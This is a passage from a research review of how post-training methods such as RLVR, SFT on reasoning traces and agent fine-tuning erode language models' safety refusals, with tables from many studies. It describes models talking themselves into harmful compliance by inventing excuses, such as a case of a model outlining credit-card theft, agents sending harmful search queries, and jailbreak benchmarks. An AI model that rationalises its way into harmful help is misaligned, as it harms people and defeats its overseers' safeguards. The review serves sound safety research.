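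Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that refusing earns nothing. If complying earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, the new probability of refusing is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e), or 0.77. A smaller β changes the result dramatically:

| Reward for complying | β | Probability of refusing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
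| 0, the same as refusing | Any value | 0.90 |

Developers commonly set the KL penalty's coefficient β well below 0.1, so the penalty would not preserve a refusal that lost the model its reward. The training data protects refusals better, because mathematics and coding datasets normally contain no harmful requests, so the model is never rewarded for complying with one. It is still an open question whether training on harmless problems changes the model's answers to harmful requests anyway.

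### Before and after RLVR

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested this on eight models derived from four versions of Qwen2.5. Six were trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, and two with SFT on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Some were public models, and the team trained the others.

The team used 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts from five sets. BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, supplied 1,000 of them. The other four sets covered hate speech (178 prompts), physical safety (100), general harmful questions (100) and controversial topics such as immigration (40). A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and the HarmBench classifier labeled each answer harmful or not.

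On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety. The results for individual models, pooled here over all 1,418 prompts, give a less reassuring picture:

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
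| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR on mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

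The average fall comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that rarely refused even before RLVR. The other four RLVR models all became more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. They include all three that started from chat models, which are the ones that matter for whether RLVR weakens refusals.

Even the large improvement in the top row is uncertain. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short answers as harmful. On BeaverTails, the share of answers it classified as harmful fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the other judge's average score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. Some of the model's answers may have become less specific without becoming refusals.

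The clearest loss was in the 32-billion-parameter chat model, whose rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That rise is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on mathematics rose from 14.3% to 17.1%, which could be due to chance. The 32-billion-parameter model's results on the other four sets hardly changed.

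The statistical test that Cho and colleagues used could not have revealed this, because it pooled all six RLVR models and was one-sided, so it tested only for an increase in harm. It found no evidence of one, with a p-value of 1.000 for the HarmBench rate. But this does not prove that RLVR was harmless to each model, because two large falls can outweigh four smaller rises in the average.

SFT still weakened refusals far more in the same 32-billion-parameter model, probably in part because it taught the model far more. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem math competition, the original model scored 13.3%. The SFT models scored 60.0% and 53.3%, while the RLVR model scored 16.7%, one more problem than the original. The SFT models also learned from different data, including long reasoning traces, which may carry their own risks. These results therefore don't show how much RLVR would weaken refusals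 if it improved a chat model as much as SFT did.

RLVR produced larger gains in the base models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of 500 harder mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its rate of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points. This is some evidence that a model can learn a lot through RLVR without becoming much more harmful, though this model also lacked a chat model's refusals.

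The wording of the test prompts also affects the results. Cho and colleagues ended every harmful prompt with "Let's think step by step", the phrase they had also used in training. When they removed the phrase from the prompts for the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model, the model's harmfulness scores changed.

### What the proof covers

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that RLVR preserves safety. They treat an answer as following one of several paths, such as refusing or working through the request. For a given prompt, s is the probability that a path leads to a safe answer, and g is the probability that it earns the reward. They show that a fully trained model's safety can change by at most this much:

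|E*[s] − E₀[s]| ≤ |Cov₀(s, w)| / E₀[w], where w = exp(g / β)

E₀ is the average under the reference model and E* is the average under the fully trained one. Cov₀ is the covariance, which measures whether safe paths tend to be rewarded. In the example above with β = 1, the covariance is −0.155 and the average of w is 1.172. Dividing the covariance by this average gives −0.13, which matches the fall from 0.90 to 0.77.

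If safety and reward are statistically independent, their covariance is 0 and safety does not change. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward meets this condition because it is 0 outside its own task. Refusing a harmful request would then receive the same reward as complying with it.

For prompts where independence fails, they give a second limit, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the trained model and the reference model. The divergence is another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This limit is not very informative when β is small. In the example with β = 0.1, it is about 3, but a probability can never change by more than 1. Cho and colleagues trained with values of β around 0.001 and below, which makes the limit even weaker.

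A more basic problem is that the proof finds the best set of answers for each prompt separately. A real model answers every prompt with the same weights, so an update that helps with algebra can also change its reply to a request for malware. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it is computed only on the training prompts.

The same reasoning would imply that SFT does not weaken refusals. The SFT loss is a sum over training examples, so a model that could adjust its response to each prompt separately would learn the answers in Alpaca and keep every refusal. In practice, models trained on Alpaca often lose refusals. A proof that ignores the weights shared across prompts therefore cannot explain why RLVR weakens refusals less than SFT does, even if it correctly describes which responses earn more reward on each prompt.

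### Training on the same prompts

A fairer comparison uses the same prompts for both methods. Chen, Razin and colleagues made this comparison in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), using four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions that software can check, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, or solving Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where given numbers are combined to reach a target.

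For SFT, the team used only the correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For RLVR, they used GRPO. They ran both methods for two passes over the prompts at the same learning rate.

The team then measured how much each model had forgotten by averaging the fall in its scores on five other tests. Two were safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The table shows this loss in percentage points, and a negative loss means the average score rose slightly.

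| Model | Task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RLVR: gain on the task | RLVR: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
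| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six comparisons, RLVR improved the model more than SFT did and still left the other scores almost unchanged, so its small losses do not simply reflect a failure to learn.

Chen and colleagues report only the average of the five tests for these models, so gains on other tests could hide a loss of refusals, though only a fairly small one. If both safety scores had fallen by 10 points, the other three scores would have needed to rise by about 20 points in total to keep the average unchanged. Llama's average fell by 3.4 points after instruction training, and that drop could have come entirely from the safety tests, without any gains elsewhere. Each safety score would then have fallen by about 8.5 points.

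In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a model scored 66.0% on the 2024 AIME after SFT, but only 17.0% to 19.7% after RLVR with GRPO on the same prompts, depending on how the reward treated formatting. The paper warns that the two methods also used different amounts of computing. Where SFT works this much better, a developer who switches to RLVR to protect refusals would give up much of the model's math performance.

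### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Unlike ordinary SFT, GRPO trains on answers the current model just wrote, usually includes a KL penalty, and weights each answer by how much better it did than others to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues changed these features one at a time.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers with each other, generally reduced what the models learned but kept forgetting low. The most likely explanation was therefore the source of the answers.

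The answers also have to be recent. When Chen and colleagues used SFT on correct answers that the original model had written in advance, the models still forgot a lot. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. After instruction training, it lost much less with its own answers (6.9 points) than with the larger model's (26.2).

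Forgetting mostly disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data. SFT on answers saved from an earlier RLVR run caused only slightly more forgetting than RLVR itself. A developer may therefore be able to get much of the protection against forgetting without running reinforcement learning, if the answers stay close to what the current model would write.

This is likely because RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time, while SFT can force it toward answers that it would almost never write. Such large changes are more likely to affect unrelated behavior. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that many different versions of a model could solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. SFT can end up arbitrarily far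 from the original.

In their experiments, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The relationship was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after SFT on its own MMLU answers, although its KL divergence was only 3.0. After RLVR on Countdown, the divergence was 34.9 but the loss was 0.9 points. The two distances come from different tasks, so they are not perfectly comparable, but distance alone does not seem to explain which models forget.

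Chen and colleagues illustrate another part of the explanation with a simple simulation that represents a model's answers as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), which penalizes the model heavily for missing any answer in the target data. SFT stretched the new curve and drew probability away from the old one. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which depends only on answers the model gives, and it moved the new curve into place without changing the old one.

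With only one curve to move, however, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. With two curves, it began to cause forgetting as the researchers moved the target farther from the starting point. RLVR may therefore be riskier for refusals when a task requires behavior very different from what the model already does.

### Runs that weakened refusals

Refusals can also become less reliable even when the average change is small. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compared OLMo 2 1B before and after its RLVR stage on one request from a real chatbot conversation. The user asked for something hurtful to say, in no more than 50 words, about their parents' plan to throw them a huge birthday party.

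Before RLVR, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, so its true compliance rate was probably below 0.006%. After RLVR, it complied about once in 100 attempts. The change was gradual. After 5% of the training, the model still refused all 50,000 times, and after 30% it complied once in 300 attempts.

To detect such changes early, Goodfire exaggerated the difference between the two checkpoints. At each step in writing an answer, a model gives every possible next token a score. Goodfire calculated new scores with this formula:

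Amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

With α set to 20, the checkpoint from 5% of the way through training complied once in 25 attempts. The tendency to comply was therefore already present, although ordinary sampling could not yet detect it. The method deliberately exaggerates such tendencies, so it cannot measure how common they are.

The request is mild, and we can't tell from one prompt how many others changed. But the result does show that a refusal can weaken during a stage that never rewards harmful answers. The word limit may matter, because OLMo 2's RLVR data included many instructions with limits that software can check. The model may have learned to follow any prompt that looks like one of these instructions, but Goodfire did not test that explanation. A standard test that samples one answer per prompt would almost certainly have recorded a refusal both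 before and after RLVR.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, report much larger drops in refusal rates. They trained three small chat models, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with two methods in which a model improves by solving problems it writes itself. The models refused 96% to 99% of the harmful requests in AdvBench before this training and about 70% to 75% after 500 updates. Most of the drop came in the first 200 updates.

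This conflicts with the near-zero forgetting in Chen and colleagues' runs. The amount of training doesn't obviously explain the difference, because those runs lasted roughly 190 to 310 updates and used larger batches. A missing KL penalty doesn't explain it convincingly either, since Chen and colleagues mostly found that removing the penalty made no difference. Training on problems the model writes itself may matter, because the training data then change as the model does. Liu and colleagues also measured refusals separately, while Chen and colleagues averaged safety with other skills.

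Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline with Absolute Zero, one of the two methods Liu and colleagues used. Absolute Zero rewards a model for proposing and solving coding problems. All four Absolute Zero models gave fewer safe answers after training. The researchers also repeated the training on two starting models, testing them every 10 updates, and safety fell steadily over 200 updates. But the training started from Qwen2.5 base and coding models, so these results are weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues' about the loss of trained refusals.

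RLVR may also change safety behavior beyond refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO-style reinforcement learning and 41.9% for SFT models. The order matches the other comparisons, but the models were trained on different data, and toxicity is not the same as failing to refuse.

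### Models that learn to search

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use tools. In a common setup, the model answers harmless factual questions by searching a collection of documents, and a program rewards it when its final answer exactly matches the known answer. This is a form of RLVR because the reward is verifiable.

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 chat models this way on about 79,000 questions. They separated the effect of training from the effect of giving the model a search tool. The table shows the share of StrongReject's plain harmful requests that got a harmful answer. A dash marks a run they did not do.

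| Model | No search | Search, before training | Search, after PPO | Search, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 20.0% |

Access to search weakened both models' refusals more than the PPO training that followed. Retrieved documents can contain harmful details, and a model that has already searched may go on to summarize what it found. After PPO, the 7B model searched more often in response to harmful requests, and more of its searches were unsafe.

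GRPO had the opposite effect, making the 7B search model less harmful while improving its answers to factual questions about as much as PPO did. Zhan and colleagues had found GRPO unstable, so they used a larger KL penalty (β = 0.05 instead of 0.01) and added a term that discouraged lowering the probability of certain answers. Either change could have protected the refusals.

A model can also keep its refusals in ordinary use but lose them in a different situation. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to search. On ordinary harmful requests, Qwen's refusal score from a judge model rose from 91.8 out of 100 before training to 92.5 after, and Llama's rose from 96.2 to 97.1.

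When the trained models searched before they had a chance to refuse, their queries were up to about 69% less safe than those of the original chat models in the same situation. They also tended to follow one harmful search with several more. Even in ordinary use, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, despite its high refusal score.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the behavior that training rewards. A query that closely repeats the user's question usually finds the answer, so training strengthens the habit of copying the request into the search box. This habit helps with factual questions but becomes dangerous when the request is harmful. Cho and colleagues' proof leaves out this kind of spillover between prompts, where a model can learn to make harmful searches without ever being rewarded for one.

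In these experiments, GRPO made searches less safe than PPO did, while Zhan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The studies measured different things and used different settings, so neither algorithm is reliably safer.

Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 safety prompts into the training questions and rewarded safe, helpful answers and safe search queries. After this training with PPO, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the StrongReject requests, compared with 36.3% after training on questions alone, and it answered factual questions just as accurately. The 3B model's rate fell proportionally less, from 63.5% to 15.0%.

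## Does imitating reasoning traces or agent transcripts weaken refusals?

SFT on reasoning traces usually weakens refusals, and some of the losses are among the largest found after training on harmless data. Training on agent transcripts also tends to weaken refusals, although the trained models carry out more harmful tasks partly because they have become more capable. Adding a small amount of safety data prevents much of the loss in refusals of plain harmful requests.

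Developers use this kind of training to pass abilities from a strong model to a weaker one, a process called distillation. The strong model solves many problems, and the weaker one learns to reproduce its reasoning traces and answers. For agents, the training examples are records of successful tool use, such as the steps that complete a task on a website.

### Two reasoning models compared with a chat model

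Ettinger and colleagues ran the safety tests they used for Olmo 3 on other developers' models too. Two of these, OpenThinker3 7B and NVIDIA's OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B, were trained mainly on reasoning traces about mathematics, code and science. The table compares them with Qwen2.5 7B, a chat model of the same size. Higher scores mean safer responses, except in the last row, where they mean less over-refusal.

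| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | OpenThinker3 7B | OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Do Anything Now | 59.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.5 | 48.8 | 42.6 |
| StrongReject | 78.2 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| XSTest | 93.8 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.3 | 99.2 | 97.1 |

On XSTest, both reasoning models score close to 56%, the score of a model that never refuses. Test settings don't explain the gap between them and the third model, because Ettinger and colleagues used the same sampling settings for all three and removed reasoning traces before scoring.

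This is a real loss for OpenThinker3, because its model card, OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker3-7B*, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its starting point. The Nemotron model's origin is less clear. Its current card, NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, lists the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, while a mirrored copy, *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B Overview*, lists the Instruct version. If the current card is right, the Nemotron model didn't start with the chat model's refusals, so its later training couldn't have removed them.

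*OpenThoughts* (2025) found the same problem in its own OpenThinker models. GPT-4o scored answers to 400 HarmBench requests, and the share rated maximally harmful was 14.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5% for three generations of OpenThinker. Over-refusal stayed between 2.4% and 5.6%, so the rise in harmful answers brought no useful drop in mistaken refusals. The third generation learned from 1.2 million examples with no dedicated safety data.

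### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek, which trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, six of these distilled models and five other reasoning models. On 310 plain harmful requests from StrongReject, R1 gave safe responses 84.7% of the time. The distilled models learned R1's reasoning but were much less safe, giving safe responses between 19.2% and 55.3% of the time.

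These figures are weak evidence of lost refusals, however, because five of the six distilled models started from base models. DeepSeek built the sixth, the 70-billion-parameter version, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare this model's replies with its parent's in 350 selected pairs. GPT-4o judged the parent's reply safer in 45.7% of pairs, and the rest were ties or wins for the distilled model. This suggests some loss, but the comparison didn't measure how often either model refused.

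Kini and colleagues report a larger drop, which is open to the same doubt. Safety scores on one set of harmful prompts fell from 80% for chat models to 20% for distilled ones. They compare DeepSeek's smallest distilled model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but according to Jiang and colleagues, the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The different starting points may explain at least some of the 60-point gap.

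Learning to reason does not necessarily weaken a model's refusals, as two other models in the *SafeChain* tests show. QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1-32B-Flash both descend from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but QwQ gave safe responses to 97.1% of the StrongReject requests and Sky-T1 to only 51.4%. On 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the gap was smaller, with 64.0% for QwQ and 50.4% for Sky-T1.

### Is the reasoning unsafe, or the answer?

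Jiang and colleagues also had the Llama Guard classifier judge reasoning traces and final answers separately, for R1 and the distilled models together:

| Reasoning | Answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

Unsafe answers nearly always followed unsafe reasoning. On StrongReject, 61% of the unsafe traces led to an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of the safe ones. In the third row's cases, the model works through something harmful in the trace but declines to give it to the user, so a product that hides the trace would hide the harmful reasoning.

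To test whether the reasoning causes the harm, Jiang and colleagues made the six distilled models start with an empty trace and answer at once. The share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55.3% to 99.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of this gain is automatic, since an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. But judging from the table, this accounts for only about 22 points on average, so many of the answers must have changed too. The models could evidently still refuse, but did so less often after reasoning. The team did not check whether skipping the trace also made the models refuse harmless requests.

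Forcing the models to reason for longer also helped, though less evenly. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 86.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 42.2%. Long reasoning is therefore not harmful in itself, and a larger model may sometimes use the extra length to correct itself.

The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because the same weights can answer with or without a reasoning trace. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Qwen3 8B's score on Do Anything Now fell from 81.2 without a trace to 53.1 with one, while its HarmBench score barely changed (74.2 to 74.0). The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 87.7 to 59.0 on Do Anything Now and from 77.3 to 67.3 on HarmBench. In these models, reasoning before answering mainly weakens resistance to jailbreaks.

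A newer pair of models shows the opposite pattern. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL 8B, which also accepts images, scored 83.0 on Do Anything Now, and the version that answers directly scored 53.8. The two were trained separately, so the difference may come from their training rather than from the reasoning trace.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

A reasoning trace can lead to a harmful answer by supplying an excuse for the request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a model asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. In its trace, the model suggests that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, although the request mentions no such purpose. It then gives the strategy. In other traces, the invented purpose is fiction or education.

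Yong and Bach tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, without jailbreaks. Attack success rates were 60% to 95% for the reasoning models and below 5% for the models they were trained from. The researchers used GPT-5 to search the reasoning traces for invented excuses, and its labels agreed well with their own on 250 examples. It found such excuses in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so self-persuasion is common but doesn't explain many of them.

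The exact rates depend on an unusual test. Every model had a fixed 500 tokens for reasoning, though such models often write thousands. The judge's threshold was also low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas *OpenThoughts* counted only answers that scored 5. These choices may help explain why two models trained only with reinforcement learning also fall in the 60% to 95% range, even though chat models lost few refusals in the RLVR experiments described earlier.

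The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach prompted them to classify each request as safe or unsafe, the models correctly labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. More than 85% of the traces with an invented excuse also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

To test whether the excuses matter, the researchers studied s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle traces. They used two directions in the model's activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. Whenever the model's trace contained an excuse, they resampled that sentence until the model wrote something else. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed the scores by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

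This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, because everything before the replaced sentence stayed the same. It doesn't directly measure how many fewer harmful answers the model would give without the excuses. In a separate test, pushing the activations toward greater perceived harm after an excuse made the model refuse more often, which links that internal state to the final answer.

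Work from 2026 still relies largely on open-weight models from 2025. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels the sentences in reasoning traces by their role in moving toward or away from compliance. Its traces come from OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two DeepSeek distilled models, and it reports that many of these models comply without any jailbreak. Because the collection keeps mainly harmful traces, it can show how harm builds up but not how often it occurs.

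In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two of DeepSeek's distilled models a set of safety rules, a jailbreak prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer broke the rules. Additional safety training made both models write fewer harmful answers, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became worse at judging answers and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed close to chance. So a model can recognize a harmful request, as in Yong and Bach's test, without being able to tell whether an answer to it is harmful.

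### Training on agent transcripts

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models on harmless examples of either web browsing or solving tasks by writing code. They measured how often each model completed harmless tasks, and how often it completed or refused harmful ones. The harmful web tasks came from WebDojo, a test the team built, and the harmful coding tasks from RedCode-Exec. Each table cell gives the rate before and after training.

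| Model | Domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
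| GPT-4o mini | Code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but not always because it refused less. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused about 83% of the harmful web tasks. Afterwards it refused slightly more of them and completed four times as many as before, so it had mostly become better at using websites. An agent can therefore seem safe before training because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks, even if it rarely refuses them.

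Llama's coding results are clearer evidence of lost refusals, because its success on harmless tasks did not change. But harmful completions rose by 23 points while refusals fell by only 13, so lost refusals can account for only slightly more than half of the increase. The small changes on the web tasks are also weak evidence, because the published percentages fit a test of 63 tasks, in which Qwen's apparent gain in refusals would amount to six tasks.

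None of the models refused many harmful agent tasks, even before this training. Llama refused only 15% of the harmful coding tasks, although it refuses nearly all plain harmful questions in chat. Much of the danger was therefore present before fine-tuning, as it was for the agents in Plaut's experiments.

Hahm and colleagues propose adding a short text to the start of each reply. They first made the fine-tuned Llama model begin with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. To find a better opening, they had a language model propose 100 candidates over 20 rounds, scored each for refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones, and used the best scorers to guide later rounds. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell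 by only 1.8%. The method works only where the developer controls how the reply begins, so for GPT-4o mini and Gemini the team added text to the end of the user's prompt instead.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) suggests that ordinary tool-use data affects more than refusals, which the study did not measure. Models trained on ToolACE, a general tool-use dataset, did worse on tests of toxic text, gender bias, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge, with no loss on MMLU. They got worse by about as much as models trained on data from agents instructed to behave badly.

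### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The best-supported cause is a lack of refusals in the training data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its parent model, adding as few as 50 safety examples with reasoning traces to the original 1,000 examples. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on two tests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an invented excuse in the trace, so the model apparently learned from the added examples to refuse despite the excuses more than to stop making them.

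Olmo 3 offers a rougher comparison on a much larger scale. The SFT data for its Think models included about 1.16 million examples built from OpenThinker3's dataset, along with the safety examples described earlier. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 67.8 on HarmBench and 91.6 on XSTest, while OpenThinker3 scored 26.7 and 59.5. The two models differ in many other ways, but the gap is consistent with this explanation. The safety data protected the Think model much less against jailbreaks, as its low Do Anything Now score showed.

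The form of the safety data also affects both safety and coding ability. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 safe responses, many of them to harmless prompts. When the responses were short answers written by GPT-3.5, the share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, but the score on a coding test fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. When they included full reasoning traces, the coding score was 39.6%, but the share of safe responses rose only to 53.4%.

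Another possible cause is that copied traces pull the model far from its own way of writing. The amount of training can't be the whole story, since 1,000 traces were enough to damage s1.1, and in Cho and colleagues' comparison its 32-billion-parameter version became more harmful than an OpenThinker model trained on far more data. Kini and colleagues measured the distance directly, using the KL divergence between a reasoning model and a chat model. For a trace z and an answer y, the total divides into two parts:

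KL(P(z, y) ‖ Q(z, y)) = KL(P(z) ‖ Q(z)) + E[KL(P(y | z) ‖ Q(y | z))]

P is the reasoning model, Q is the chat model, and E is the average over the traces that the reasoning model writes. A model can therefore be very far from its parent because of its traces alone, even if both would give the same answer after any given trace. Small differences at each token also add up, so longer traces tend to give larger totals.

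On ethics questions, divergence from the chat model was about 410 for an SFT model, 27 for a distilled one and 19 for one trained with reinforcement learning. The SFT models also behaved worst overall. But on prompts meant to elicit toxic text, the distilled and reinforcement-learning models had similar divergences (357 and 346), while their average toxicity was 20.3% and 31.4% respectively. Divergence is a warning sign, and Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. None of these studies trained a chat model on traces in its own style, which would be a direct test.

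Thousands of examples that all end in a solution might also teach a model to solve whatever it receives. Yong and Bach found support for this in s1.1-7B. At the last token of harmful prompts, before the model had written anything, its compliance score was strongly positive, while its parent model's was strongly negative. Pushing s1.1-7B's activations against the compliance direction brought back some refusals. But training on traces can also increase refusals. Kini and colleagues' SFT models refused 82.7% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.5% for the chat models.

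Finally, training may make the model less likely to open with the words that used to begin its refusals. Before agent training, all of Llama's refusals on Hahm and colleagues' web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the most probable first words were the start of an action. Forcing responses to begin with "I can't" restored those refusals, but on coding tasks it raised the refusal rate only from 2.6% to 11.1%.

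For reasoning models, the first words seem to matter less than what follows them. Jiang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek's distilled models a one-sentence trace that began with "Okay" and said the model could answer without much thought. Although refusals rarely start this way, the models with 7 billion parameters or more responded safely to 94% to 99.7% of the plain requests in StrongReject. They gave unsafe responses far more often when they wrote a long trace of their own.

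## Why can a little training undo safety training?

A little training can undo safety training because refusing seems to depend on only a small change to the model, which can still answer harmful requests. The choice of training data doesn't fully explain the damage. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, and its attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

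Some researchers attribute the loss of refusals to a weakness in the safety training itself. They suggest that it mainly changes the first few words of a reply, that it depends on a small share of the weights, or that it uses too little data compared with pretraining. Others treat lost refusals as ordinary forgetting. The evidence is strongest for the explanation based on the first few words and weakest for the one based on the amount of data.

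### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They measured the depth of the change in three steps:

1. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 requests.
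2. They gave a chat model and its base model the request and the first few tokens of that answer, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token.
3. They repeated the comparison at each position in the answer.

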